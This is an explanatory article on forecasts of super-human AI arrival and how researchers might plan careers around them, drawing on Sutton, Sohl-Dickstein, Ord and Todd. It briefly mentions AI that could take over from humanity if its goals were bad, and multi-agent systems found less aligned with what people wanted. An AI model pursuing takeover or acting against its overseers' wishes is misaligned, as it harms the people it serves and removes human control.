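# Super-human AI and research planning: should researchers expect it in their lifetime and plan their careers around it?

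## Richard Sutton's advice to researchers and the terms it depends on

Super-human AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who study the question disagree by decades about when it will arrive. The date matters to researchers because a doctorate takes around five years and a research programme can take twenty. In January 2015 Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, told colleagues that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving in their lifetimes and that they should allow for this in their career plans. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work.

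The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, held the meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Sutton gave one of four overview talks on the morning of Saturday 3 January. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, attended, as did Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI.

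### From a forecast to career advice

Sutton, in *Creating Human-level AI*, the slides of the talk, argued in five steps:

1. If people are biological machines, then people will eventually reverse-engineer them and understand how they work. Designers can then improve on the original, with materials that evolution did not have and by trying things much faster than biology does. So human-level AI is possible.
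2. It will very probably happen, "say 90%". Humanity might destroy itself first. Otherwise the economic incentives are strong, and too many independent actors stand to gain for anyone to forbid or control the work.
3. Nobody knows the date, but one can make an educated guess: a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never.
4. So there is a significant chance of human-level AI within the expected lifetimes of everyone in the room.
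5. So "we should take the possibility into account in our career plans."

The claim that people are machines, even if fully accepted, is as consistent with super-human AI arriving in 2400 as in 2040. To support his dates, Sutton showed a chart of computer power per $1,000, which doubles every 18 months. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about a thousand times more computing after 15 years and about a hundred thousand times more after 25. He also discussed chess, Go, language and vision, where researchers had thought human ideas were key but large-scale search or learning turned out to matter more. For Go, he extended a trend line to a computer world champion in 2025. These are decent reasons to expect progress, but they don't justify choosing 25% over 15% or 40%, and Sutton presented his numbers as a guess.

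The last two steps on the slide are separate claims: a forecast that human-level AI may come within a lifetime, and advice that researchers should plan for it. The advice needs a further premise about why the prospect should change what someone does now. The prospect matters to a decision only if the best choice depends on whether human-level AI arrives, and if the person has to choose before finding out. A student choosing between two thesis topics that human-level AI would make equally pointless could accept all of Sutton's numbers and learn nothing about which to pick. The numbers could matter to someone choosing between one six-year project and three two-year projects, because an arrival in year five would leave the long project unfinished but two of the short ones done.

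The rest of the talk contains some candidates for the missing premise, though they favor rather different careers. Sutton compared AI with the discovery of DNA's structure and with Darwin's discovery of evolution, which suggests that an ambitious scientist would want to take part. He interpreted the history of AI as showing that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run, which bears on what sort of research to do. He closed with how people should share power with AIs, which would require new social, legal and political mechanisms.

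Sutton has mostly kept the same forecast. In *The Future of AI*, the abstract of a later talk, Sutton (2016) wrote that artificial superintelligences were "not imminent" but might well occur within our lifetimes, so he was forecasting on a scale of decades. After the Turing Award, he again gave a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, in an interview for BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*. Jin (2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*, reported from a conference in China that in July 2026 Sutton had lowered his estimate for 2030 to 10% but kept 50% for 2040.

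AI has changed a great deal since then. At the end of 2026, AI systems write software, carry out long tasks as autonomous agents, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the preceding 18 months and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress. By November, prominent forecasters were moving their predicted dates earlier, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

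### Human-level, super-human and transformative AI

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Definitions vary so much that a forecast means little without a stated definition.

Sutton says human-level AI will arrive when people understand the principles of intelligence well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as themselves. (Following the AI pioneer John McCarthy, he took intelligence to be the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and a matter of degree.) The usual definition concerns what a system can do, while Sutton's also concerns what its makers understand. If a company trained a system that did nearly all cognitive work, but nobody could explain why it succeeded, the system would be human-level AI by the usual definition, but it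 is doubtful that it would meet Sutton's.

This matters because Sutton doubts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lead to full intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put the skilled use of language at 20% or a quarter of intelligence. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said at MIT that his own design for an intelligent agent needs reliable continual learning, meaning neural networks that keep learning without losing what they already know, and that the field doesn't have it yet. He may be right about all of this, but an employer can hand work to a system that nobody understands, so his dates could turn out too late for someone planning a career even if he is right about the event he has in mind.

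Super-human AI goes beyond human-level AI and is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is better than them by a wide margin. An early version of the idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1964 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes this passage and Good's inference that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. AI doing the research that produces better AI is now called recursive self-improvement. If it works well, super-human AI could follow human-level AI quickly, leaving researchers little time to adjust.

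Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, offers some markers: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold with careers in mind, because people generally want their plans to produce results before it, and events will probably disrupt any plan that matures afterwards.

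A capability and its effects can arrive at quite different times. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation as separate claims, and points out that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. A biologist might therefore see super-human AI arrive and still run much the same laboratory for years. The effects could also come first, since AI that is still worse than the best people at many things could take over most of a particular job.

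None of these thresholds is sharp. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2025), in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, compares the argument over AGI to an argument over early flying machines. One glides for 100 metres and crashes, the next stays up for five minutes but can't be steered, and a later one flies under control for almost an hour. People could have debated at length which of them first counted as flying, but that debate looks silly today. Ord agrees that the concepts are useful from a distance and less so close up, and thinks it is already debatable whether current systems count as AGI. Umang Bhatt and co-authors object to using humans as the yardstick, in a *Science* article described in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). If vague thresholds blur the date of AGI by two years, that hardly matters to someone who expects it in 2045, but it matters a lot to a student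 who will finish in 2029 and expects AGI at about that time.

### Reading the forecast as a distribution

A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which some stated level of AI arrives. In 2015, Sutton gave a 25% probability to arrival before 2030, 25% to between 2030 and 2040, 40% to after 2040, and 10% to never. His median arrival date was therefore 2040, with a 50% chance of arrival by then and a 50% chance of arrival later or never. The median isn't necessarily the year he considered most likely, which can't be determined from these figures.

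For planning, it often helps to use the survival probability S(t), the chance that human-level AI has not arrived t years after the forecast. Sutton's 2015 figures give S(15) = 0.75 and S(25) = 0.50, and S(t) never falls below 0.10. Survival probabilities can also be used to update the forecast as the years pass. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2030, the chance that it arrives in the following ten years is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.75, or one in three, up from the one in four that Sutton gave those same years in 2015.

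The same arithmetic sheds some light on Sutton's drop from 25% to 10% for 2030. Let x be the probability he had in effect placed on the years from 2015 to mid-2026. Nothing he would count as human-level AI arrived in those years, so x has to come out and the remainder has to scale up, which leaves (0.25 − x) / (1 − x) for arrival by 2030. If he had spread his 25% evenly over the 15 years, x would be about 0.19 and the result about 7%. So the lower figure needs no change of mind. His figure for 2040 is more interesting, because (0.50 − x) / (1 − x) is below 50% for any positive x, and on the even spread it is 38%. By staying at 50% Sutton has become somewhat more confident about the years up to 2040. (In 2026 he was speaking of when people will understand intelligence at a deep level, which is close to his 2015 definition but may not be identical. These are also round guesses and won't bear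 much more arithmetic than this.)

Sutton spoke of researchers' lifetimes, which are longer than their careers. His 2026 figures give super-human AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. For a researcher who is 60 in 2026, retires at 67 and lives to 87, a straight line between those figures gives about a 22% chance of arrival before retirement in 2033. The chance within that researcher's lifetime, which runs to 2053, is above 50%. For a doctoral student who is 25 in 2026, the chances before retirement and within a lifetime hardly differ, because the student will be 39 in 2040 and have almost three decades of work left. On this forecast, super-human AI will probably arrive after the older researcher retires but in the middle of the student's career.

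### What the researcher wants

The advice also depends on what a career is for. Most researchers have several aims at once, and super-human AI affects them differently.

For someone who wants to make a discovery, the relevant number is S(t) on the day the project ends. On the same straight line through Sutton's 2026 figures, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that human-level AI will arrive before the end of a ten-year project that starts in late 2026, and it might then reach the result first. For someone who wants to influence how AI turns out, work done before human-level AI arrives matters most, and even a brilliant contribution may have no effect if it comes two years after that.

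A researcher's livelihood changes on a different timeline from AI's abilities, because it depends on how fast universities and companies change what they pay for. Sohl-Dickstein expects very capable AI soon but allows that there may be tenured professors for centuries.

The pleasure of understanding something has no obvious deadline. In 2003, when Sutton had cancer and expected to die within months, he took a job at Alberta and kept working on the same research. He told Sequoia Capital that the reason was probably habit, or possibly vanity. The pleasure of understanding won't comfort everyone, because part of the satisfaction of research is being the one who does something new. Sohl-Dickstein expects to need another source of self-worth once machines do novel science, and admits that he doesn't have a good answer.

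Sutton's recent advice to young researchers would apply almost whenever general intelligence arrives. Jin (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, reports that he cited a median estimate of 2040, which could be perhaps ten years too late or twenty too early, and then told them to develop a deep understanding of one area, think independently of authority and write a page of notes every day for at least a year.

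Others base more specific plans on the prospect of super-human AI. Sohl-Dickstein, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, thinks machines may be able to do researchers' intellectual work within about two to five years, and wants researchers to choose projects and careers with that in mind. Ord thinks the date cannot be determined from the evidence, and wants people to plan for a range of dates from a few years to many decades away. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, regards AI as a normal technology and thinks human roles can adapt to it gradually, unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

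## The view that researchers should plan for super-human AI within a few years

Sohl-Dickstein has been arguing for this view since August 2025, in a talk titled *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*. The first few words of the title come from a book by the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch, starting around 1950, in which human activity shapes the planet. It could be very short if people soon stop being the main intellects driving change. Sohl-Dickstein gave the talk at Harvard and MIT, then in April 2026 at a workshop on science after AGI, and in June at Stanford.

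Sohl-Dickstein began several slides with the premise that he has two to five years left to contribute intellectually to the world, and asked what he should do with that time. Counted from the first version of the talk, that period ends between August 2027 and August 2030.

### Why Sohl-Dickstein expects so little time

Much of Sohl-Dickstein's case rests on trend lines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the length of software tasks by how long people took to do them, and found the length at which each AI model succeeded half the time. In 2025 that length was doubling about every seven months, and he extrapolated to a full day's work by early 2027. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), an abridged transcript of the Stanford talk, he said the length had grown about tenfold in less than a year, faster than he had predicted. Doubling every seven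 months would give slightly more than threefold growth in a year. He had also guessed in August 2025 that models would solve open problems in mathematics within about six months. By June 2026 he could point to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which models had begun to solve about seven months earlier.

At MIT, an audience member objected that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that growth must eventually level off, since even the volume of space that people can reach grows only with the cube of time. What matters is whether it levels off before or after AI reaches human level, and he thinks physical limits on resources are very far away. That answers only part of the objection, because progress could also slow for lack of good methods. He replies that whenever people have managed to measure something models couldn't do,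 models have soon learned to do it. At Stanford, he asked doubters to turn the missing ability into a benchmark and track it, which seems a fair request.

He expects AI to affect researchers in two phases. For a while, people who can direct teams of AI agents may do in a week what used to take years, and demand for the best few percent of workers will rise sharply. Later, machines will be better at nearly all intellectual work, and demand for human workers will fall to almost nothing because they will add little. An academic's job is to think new thoughts, and it is hard to say what the job becomes once a machine can produce better ones on request. So he tells students that their present career path may not exist in ten or twenty years, and that those who stay in academia should do something that is only possible there.

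Researchers have to learn the tools now, even though they are awkward, to benefit from the first phase. Sohl-Dickstein has Claude, Anthropic's AI model, make his plots, and by June 2026 he rarely read the code behind them. He writes first drafts himself because he thinks people work out what they believe by writing, and that delegating a draft means delegating that thinking too.

### The student who expected AGI in three years

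A conversation with a graduate student prompted the talk. The student expected AGI in about three years, but later in the conversation described a plan to finish a PhD in two years, find a postdoctoral position and then apply for faculty jobs. "You can't have this split system," Sohl-Dickstein told the audience, objecting that the student held the belief when talking about AI over a beer but dropped it when making life plans.

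The PhD fits within the three years, but most of the postdoc and all of the faculty job would come after the date when the student expects AGI. By then, according to the student, a machine could do the intellectual part of the faculty job.

The plan and the belief could still be consistent. Suppose "AGI in three years" meant a 50% chance. The student might think that nothing a junior researcher does will matter much if AGI arrives on time, and so might sensibly plan for the half of cases in which it doesn't. To show that this is a mistake, Sohl-Dickstein needs there to be something better for the student to do in the next three years. He thinks there is, but that is a further claim, and the charge of inconsistency depends on it. (Consistency also doesn't tell the student which of the two to change. Someone who finds that they can't bring themselves to act on a three-year timeline may have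 learned that they never really believed it.)

The pattern extends beyond students. In *Parting Thoughts*, the end of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series predicting AGI within the decade, its author admits to having taken these ideas seriously for years but kept them abstract. Conrad (2026), who funds work on alternatives to meat, sees a similar problem among funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad thinks that colleagues outside AI are preparing too little for AGI, and is about 70% confident that some version of this is right.

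A milder mismatch may be more common. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) describes people who expect AI to keep improving at what it already does, such as coding and helping with research, but plan as if it will never gain new skills, such as good strategic planning. A scientist who plans to leave routine analysis to AI and keep choosing the research questions is making this assumption. It may be correct, but it needs a justification, since models have recently gained new skills quickly.

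### Small choices early in exponential growth

Sohl-Dickstein thinks there is something better to do because small choices early in a process of exponential growth can have enormous consequences. Around 1980, two scientists proposed a standard protocol for email, and people can now email anyone, whichever provider they use. Nobody did the same for chat until a decade later, so chat users can still only reach people on the same service. His other examples include the hobby project that became the Linux operating system, the choice of lead as a petrol additive, and the release of rabbits in Australia. He thinks AI is at a similar stage and that its future may depend on which problems researchers choose, where they work, and whether they build models that people can inspect.

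The examples show that some early choices matter a great deal, but not that a typical one does, because he picked them with hindsight. A list of forgotten protocols from 1980 would be much longer. The people responsible for the lead and the rabbits presumably meant well but did great harm, so the ability to influence an outcome is of little use to someone who can't tell which choices will help.

Fast growth in computing power also doesn't show that the present is especially "early". Sohl-Dickstein expects the computing power used for AI to grow about 10,000-fold between 2025 and 2030, so that today's level will look like zero on an ordinary graph. But any point on an exponential curve looks like that after enough further growth. He also says that the computing used to train the largest models grew about ten-million-fold over the past decade, so a researcher in 2016 could have made the same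 argument with a curve almost as steep. The present would be special if people were about to lose their influence, or if standards and institutions were about to become hard to change. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the growth rate.

The argument is much easier to accept for research close to AI, and most of the fields that he recommends are close to it:

- using AI for science, for instance to model fusion reactors and weather or to find new materials, which he expects to be almost purely beneficial;
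- studying AI models as a scientist would study a brain or an economy, including interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside them;
- safety research, which is small for its importance and where many of the basic questions are still missing;
- predicting what future systems will do, especially many AI agents working together, which in his own experiments were more capable than single agents and generally less aligned with what people wanted;
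- giving people fair access to AI and the wealth it produces, which includes making it easier to use;
- policy and government, where people with deep technical knowledge are very scarce.

He told an audience that included many neuroscientists that they already know how to study thinking systems and should now study artificial ones. The list is much less useful to a medieval historian.

### Two pictures of a career

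Some people in AI policy reach the same conclusion by considering how the good a person does is spread over a career. One view is that someone does about the same amount of good each year for thirty years or more, rising slightly with seniority, so a few unproductive years at the start do little harm if they improve all the later ones. Another is that most of a career's effect comes from a few short periods when decisions that had been stuck for years suddenly become possible, and nobody can reliably predict when those periods will come.

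Whether a credential is worthwhile depends heavily on how long the career will last. Suppose someone has H useful years left and spends k of them in training, producing nothing during that time. The training is worthwhile only if it multiplies their yearly output afterwards by more than H / (H − k). For a six-year doctorate in a thirty-year career, that is 30/24, so the doctorate has to make its holder 25% more productive, which is plausible. With ten useful years left, it has to make them two and a half times as productive. With four years left, no improvement is enough, because the useful years end before the student graduates.

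A short career is a reason to train faster, but because windows of opportunity are also unpredictable, people should stay free to change what they work on. The usual comparison is with March 2020, when governments had to respond to COVID-19 within weeks. Some of the people who mattered most then had no special preparation, but they were in the right place and reacted quickly. Others had spent years writing pandemic plans that became useful, so the example also supports long preparation, provided it is finished when the window opens. Advocates of this view accept this, and suggest doing slow policy work now while keeping the contacts and spare time needed to drop it.

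Advocates also recommend small experiments. When a field changes every few months, people can't work out just by thinking what has become possible or what they would be good at, but they can find out quickly by running a small trial. Past failures become weak evidence, because a proposal that officials ignored in March may interest them in August. Advocates say they have seen people who knew very little become leading experts on a narrow policy question within about a year. That is believable for questions so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, but the advocates don't say how many people tried and failed.

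*Why AGI could be here soon*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, advises people with some experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then to apply for jobs. 80,000 Hours says beginners might find an entry-level job or a fellowship right away, but should otherwise expect to spend one to three years building skills.

One advocate of planning for windows, writing in 2026, thought it likely that AI would be able to automate all AI research and development in around four years, and gave a chance of about 10% that recursive self-improvement would be possible within one year. These figures are consistent only if the yearly chance rises. At a steady 10% a year, the chance over four years is 34%. To reach 50%, the yearly chance has to average about 18% in the second, third and fourth years. The same advocate has come to dislike giving arrival dates,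 because naming a date gives the impression that life will be fairly normal until then, and AI may disrupt careers well before it can improve itself.

### What the view needs to be true

Both arguments assume that super-human AI will arrive soon, that researchers can achieve an unusual amount before it does, and that they can achieve little afterwards. A near date alone would not be a reason to change plans, because researchers might have nothing special to contribute beforehand, or might be able to contribute just as much afterwards.

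Perhaps the least examined assumption is that people can achieve little once super-human AI arrives. *the future will be weirder than that* applies it to charitable projects and concludes that teaching people to use AI tools will be useful only for a limited time, since smarter AI will be easier to use and will later make the skill irrelevant. In research, the assumption holds better in some fields than in others. Sohl-Dickstein tells researchers to imagine AI doing anything they can do at a computer or in a paper notebook. His claim about laboratory work, made at Stanford, was only that he would be surprised if robots weren't doing physical experiments within 10 to 15 years. By his account, an experimental chemist might have useful work for a decade after a theorist in the same department has none left.

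### Small probabilities and company interests

One objection is that a 10% chance of super-human AI within a few years doesn't justify planning as though it were certain. Suppose a researcher who prepares for early arrival gains G if it happens and loses L if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of early arrival, preparing is worthwhile only if G is more than nine times L, whereas with a 50% chance G only has to be larger than L.

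The best reply is that the 10% covers a single year. Even at a steady 10% a year, the chance that super-human AI arrives during a six-year doctorate is 47%. Advocates can add that L is often small. Two hundred hours of reading takes about five weeks of work, and would be worth doing even if the chance were fairly small. Leaving a doctorate or a secure job is a much larger loss, and the objection is strong in those cases.

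L and G also vary with the person. In a podcast interview with Qureshi, Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, described scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior government official can use influence now, while a new graduate has hardly any and may do better to build some. But as Ord told Wiblin, broad uncertainty doesn't entitle people to pick whichever timeline suits them.

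The other objection is that some of the people giving this advice work for AI companies. Sohl-Dickstein works for Anthropic, which gains if investors expect powerful AI soon and if good scientists leave universities to work on it. He said he was speaking partly "selfishly" when he urged neuroscientists to study AI models. Even if everyone is honest, there is a selection effect. He reports that people in San Francisco's AI companies mostly expect AGI within a few years and see no clear obstacles, whereas people in biotechnology immediately list the difficulties when asked whether falling cancer rates mean an end to cancer. He takes this contrast as evidence, but researchers who saw large obstacles to AGI would have been less likely to join those companies.

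People at the AI companies may still be right, and they see new systems before anyone else does. Some people outside the companies also expect super-human AI soon, and they want delays that are hardly in the companies' commercial interest. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute and now at the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years and wants to slow AI development now, according to Reed. He is most uncertain about whether models will stay much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that need judgement and long-term planning. Many scientists would say most of their work needs judgement and long-term planning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presented a plan for delaying superintelligence in an interview for Lawfare.

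University scientists have begun to make similar predictions, though usually without dates. *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) describes a session on future-proofing a science career at a large physics meeting in Denver, where Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz told early-career researchers that AI would keep getting better at physics and that "We will not." His prediction gives students good reason to expect AI to overtake physicists at some point, but it doesn't help them decide whether to plan for 2029 or 2045.

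## The view that researchers should plan for a wide range of arrival dates

Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks students should plan around every credible arrival date instead of choosing between 2029 and 2045. He made this case in *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026.

His own range is very wide, with a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He therefore sees a one in ten chance that it arrives before about March 2029 and a one in ten chance that it has not arrived by 2126. His forecast requires two of his markers for transformative AI at once, the ability to take over and a doubled rate of progress. That is a high bar, so someone who gives earlier dates for a weaker system may not disagree with him.

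### Why the range is so wide

Part of the case for this view is that well-informed people continue to disagree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord reasons that when two equally informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be nearer the truth about half the time. The relevant knowledge is also spread across several fields. For example, economists have studied many earlier waves of automation, and few AI researchers know that work well.

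A simple way to act on this is to average the forecasts. If one expert gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2031 and another gives 10%, the average is 35%. The combined forecast usually covers a wider range of dates than the individual forecasts, because it reflects the disagreement between the experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty.

The argument assumes that the experts are about equally reliable. Someone with good reason to trust one group should give it more weight, which will move the average towards that group. But the combined forecast will be narrow only if the trusted forecasters are confident about the date, and most aren't. Every 80% interval in Epoch AI's 2023 collection of leading estimates was at least 50 years wide. Even Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, has a broad distribution.

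Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July 2026 for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, was nervous about relying on these wide intervals. He suspected that Kokotajlo's group had modelled the fast scenarios in detail and then added some probability for everything taking longer. He was also unsure whether the late dates reflected the technical difficulty of AI or the possibility that a war might delay it.

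Ord replied that for most purposes people need to know when the systems will exist, which can be much later than when companies could have built them. If governments agree to a ban and it still holds in 2035, researchers will have had those extra years to work. That is a good answer for anyone planning a career, but it doesn't really address Wiblin's suspicion. If the late dates are mostly an allowance for the unknown, the wide intervals reflect forecasters' distrust of their own models and are poor evidence of how likely the systems are to arrive in the 2050s.

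### What a single date leaves out

Kokotajlo's forecast shows how much a single number can hide. As of March 2026, his distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" had these features:

- The most likely year, or mode, was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then.
- The median was 2030.
- The 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

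Kokotajlo's probability curve rises steeply to a peak in 2028 and then falls slowly, so the median date is later than the peak. Journalists could accurately report either that he considered 2028 the most likely year or that he thought it would probably take longer. Ord thinks most people who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five, whereas Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25. Ord would rather tell a policymaker that nobody knows when it will arrive.

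He also splits the forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the term that ends in January 2029, 35% for the next one, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Under this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

If super-human AI hadn't arrived by January 2029, these figures would put the chance of it arriving in the next term at 49% (35/72), up from 35%. If that term also passed without it, the chance for the following term would be 35% (13/37). So on this forecast, someone who reaches 2033 without super-human AI should expect to wait longer from then than someone who reaches 2029 without it. A researcher who remembers only the median would expect the opposite, thinking that super-human AI was overdue and so must be close.

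### Planning without a date

Ord argues that uncertainty doesn't justify picking a convenient date. His example is a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but that doesn't entitle the mayor to carry on as usual. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord added that one year is enough time to prepare an evacuation but not to build earthworks that would divert the lava. Ten years is enough for the earthworks, so a sensible mayor prepares the evacuation and also starts on the earthworks.

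Ord also warns against waiting for the experts to agree. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be possible. This may be a little too strong. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* predicts that growth in computing power and research staff will hit bottlenecks between about 2028 and 2032, so that either AGI arrives by around then or progress slows significantly. If that is right, people in 2033 will know much more than they do now about how far off AGI is. That doesn't justify waiting until then to act, but it does favour plans with a natural review point in the early 2030s, such as a doctorate that ends in 2031, over plans that may lack one, such as a twenty-year observing programme.

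For early arrival, Ord recommends hedging: putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if it comes soon. He thinks governments, civil society and academics do far too little of this. But he suspects that people who already work on making AI go well have gone past hedging and are betting on an early date. (He isn't sure, since it is hard to know everything that everyone is working on.)

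His reason for hedging concerns society's preparedness, and it doesn't automatically apply to every researcher. A botanist studying how roots grow can do that work equally well whether or not governments are prepared for AI. Whether she should hedge depends on what she could personally lose, such as her income or the chance to publish a result first.

Preparing for late arrival is hard because so much else will have changed by then. If transformative AI came in 2028, the US president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as today. By 2035, Ord suggests, a burst bubble may have put some of the leading companies out of business, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is less than ten years old and may have been replaced by another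 design. He told 80,000 Hours that national or international projects might be in the lead by then, and that if unemployment were high, politicians might win votes by slowing AI.

So he advises people who take late dates seriously to be more open to approaches that wouldn't work today, such as an international treaty, and less keen on plans that depend on present conditions. He also advises them to spend less time on daily AI news and to be slower to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. The same reasoning applies to choosing a supervisor, since a student who joins a laboratory mainly for its ties to one AI company is betting on an early date, or at least on that company lasting.

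### Why individuals specialise

Nobody can do all of this at once, so Ord argues that the community should cover the range of dates while each person works on the part they are best placed for. People who can achieve something now should do so, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or reach a position of influence shouldn't give it up just because AI might arrive first.

A community should spread its effort across several plans, even though a person often shouldn't. If someone's results are proportional to the time they put in, splitting their time equally between two plans gives the average of what the two would give, which can't be better than the better plan. The result is often worse than the average, because a half-finished doctorate is worth much less than half of a finished one. In a community, however, the hundredth person to join a problem usually adds less than the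 tenth, so past some point the next person does more good on a plan that few others are following.

Ord has been particularly frustrated by advocates of short timelines who, he says, tell everyone to do only work that will produce results within a year. Wiblin said he hadn't heard anyone go quite that far. Ord defends longer projects partly because, on his forecast, one that needs five years loses only about a fifth of its expected value. One of his examples is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's search for ways to build AI with stronger safety guarantees. That work might come too late, but if governments ever want to delay superintelligence, it will help to have a safer approach that makes the delay worthwhile. Wiblin saw a gap in current work, as he knew of no organisation whose mission was to work out what to do when there is no work left for humans.

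The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of the essay but thinks most people should still focus on early dates. In a reply that Wiblin read out in the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He thinks work aimed at early dates has more leverage because fewer people do it, less will have changed by the time it is needed, and early arrival is riskier. He also expects this work to remain fairly useful if AI arrives late.

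Ord agreed with many of these points but said they don't apply to everyone. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior AI policy job in government by 2035 may have a very good plan, and it has no two-year version. Greenblatt's claim about late dates is probably right for a safety technique, which people can keep using and improving. It seems weaker for careers, because three years of urgent short projects don't give someone the standing that three years of promotions would.

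The advice to specialise has two weaknesses for an individual researcher. The researcher has to know what everyone else is doing to tell which part of the range of dates needs another person, and Ord himself finds that hard to judge. Nobody coordinates these choices, so there is also a risk that if everyone hears that long projects are neglected, too many people start one.

The other weakness matters more to people planning their own careers. A community can do well even if a third of its members work on projects that come to nothing, provided that the rest succeed. But each person in that third has only one career, and the success of the wider portfolio does little to help them. They need some protection of their own, such as savings or a skill that would be useful under several arrival dates. This is presumably why 80,000 Hours tells everyone to have a backup plan in case AGI takes much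 longer or doesn't happen.

### Todd's scenarios and career stages

Todd's advice gives an individual more to go on. In May 2026, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, he described three scenarios:

1. People at the leading AI companies are right. They build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and more general AGI follows in 2028, 2029 or 2030.
2. They are somewhat too optimistic. They have overlooked bottlenecks, growth in computing power slows a little, and the automated researcher comes in the early 2030s.
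3. Current methods run out fairly soon, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress reaches a plateau that could last several decades.

More time makes it more worthwhile to build career capital (skills, credentials and contacts) and explore options. Todd thinks a new graduate might become 10 or even 100 times more able to help by spending ten years rising through government. An official who already has that influence would gain much less by waiting. So he suggests that younger people generally aim at medium-term scenarios, while established people can concentrate on the shortest one.

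He sums this up with two curves. A person's ability to help rises over time, the leverage of work on AI falls as more people take it up, and the best year to aim for is where the curves cross. This can't be literally right, because the curves measure different things and where they cross depends on the units. The best year is the one when ability multiplied by leverage is highest, which comes when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. The calculation should also account for the chance that AI arrives first.

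Suppose a graduate's ability will grow tenfold over ten years, or about 26% a year, while leverage falls by 15% a year. Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI within five years implies a chance of about 95.6% that it won't arrive in a given year. One more year of preparation then multiplies what the graduate can expect to achieve by 1.26 × 0.85 × 0.956, or about 1.02, so preparing is only slightly better than starting now. For someone who gives a 50% chance within five years, the last factor is 0.87 and the product is 0.93, so starting now is better. An official whose ability grows by only 3% a year should start now on either forecast.

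The 15% is made up, and small changes to it would reverse the graduate's result. This means that graduates who agree about AI can reasonably choose differently if one of them is learning faster, and that the official hardly needs a forecast.

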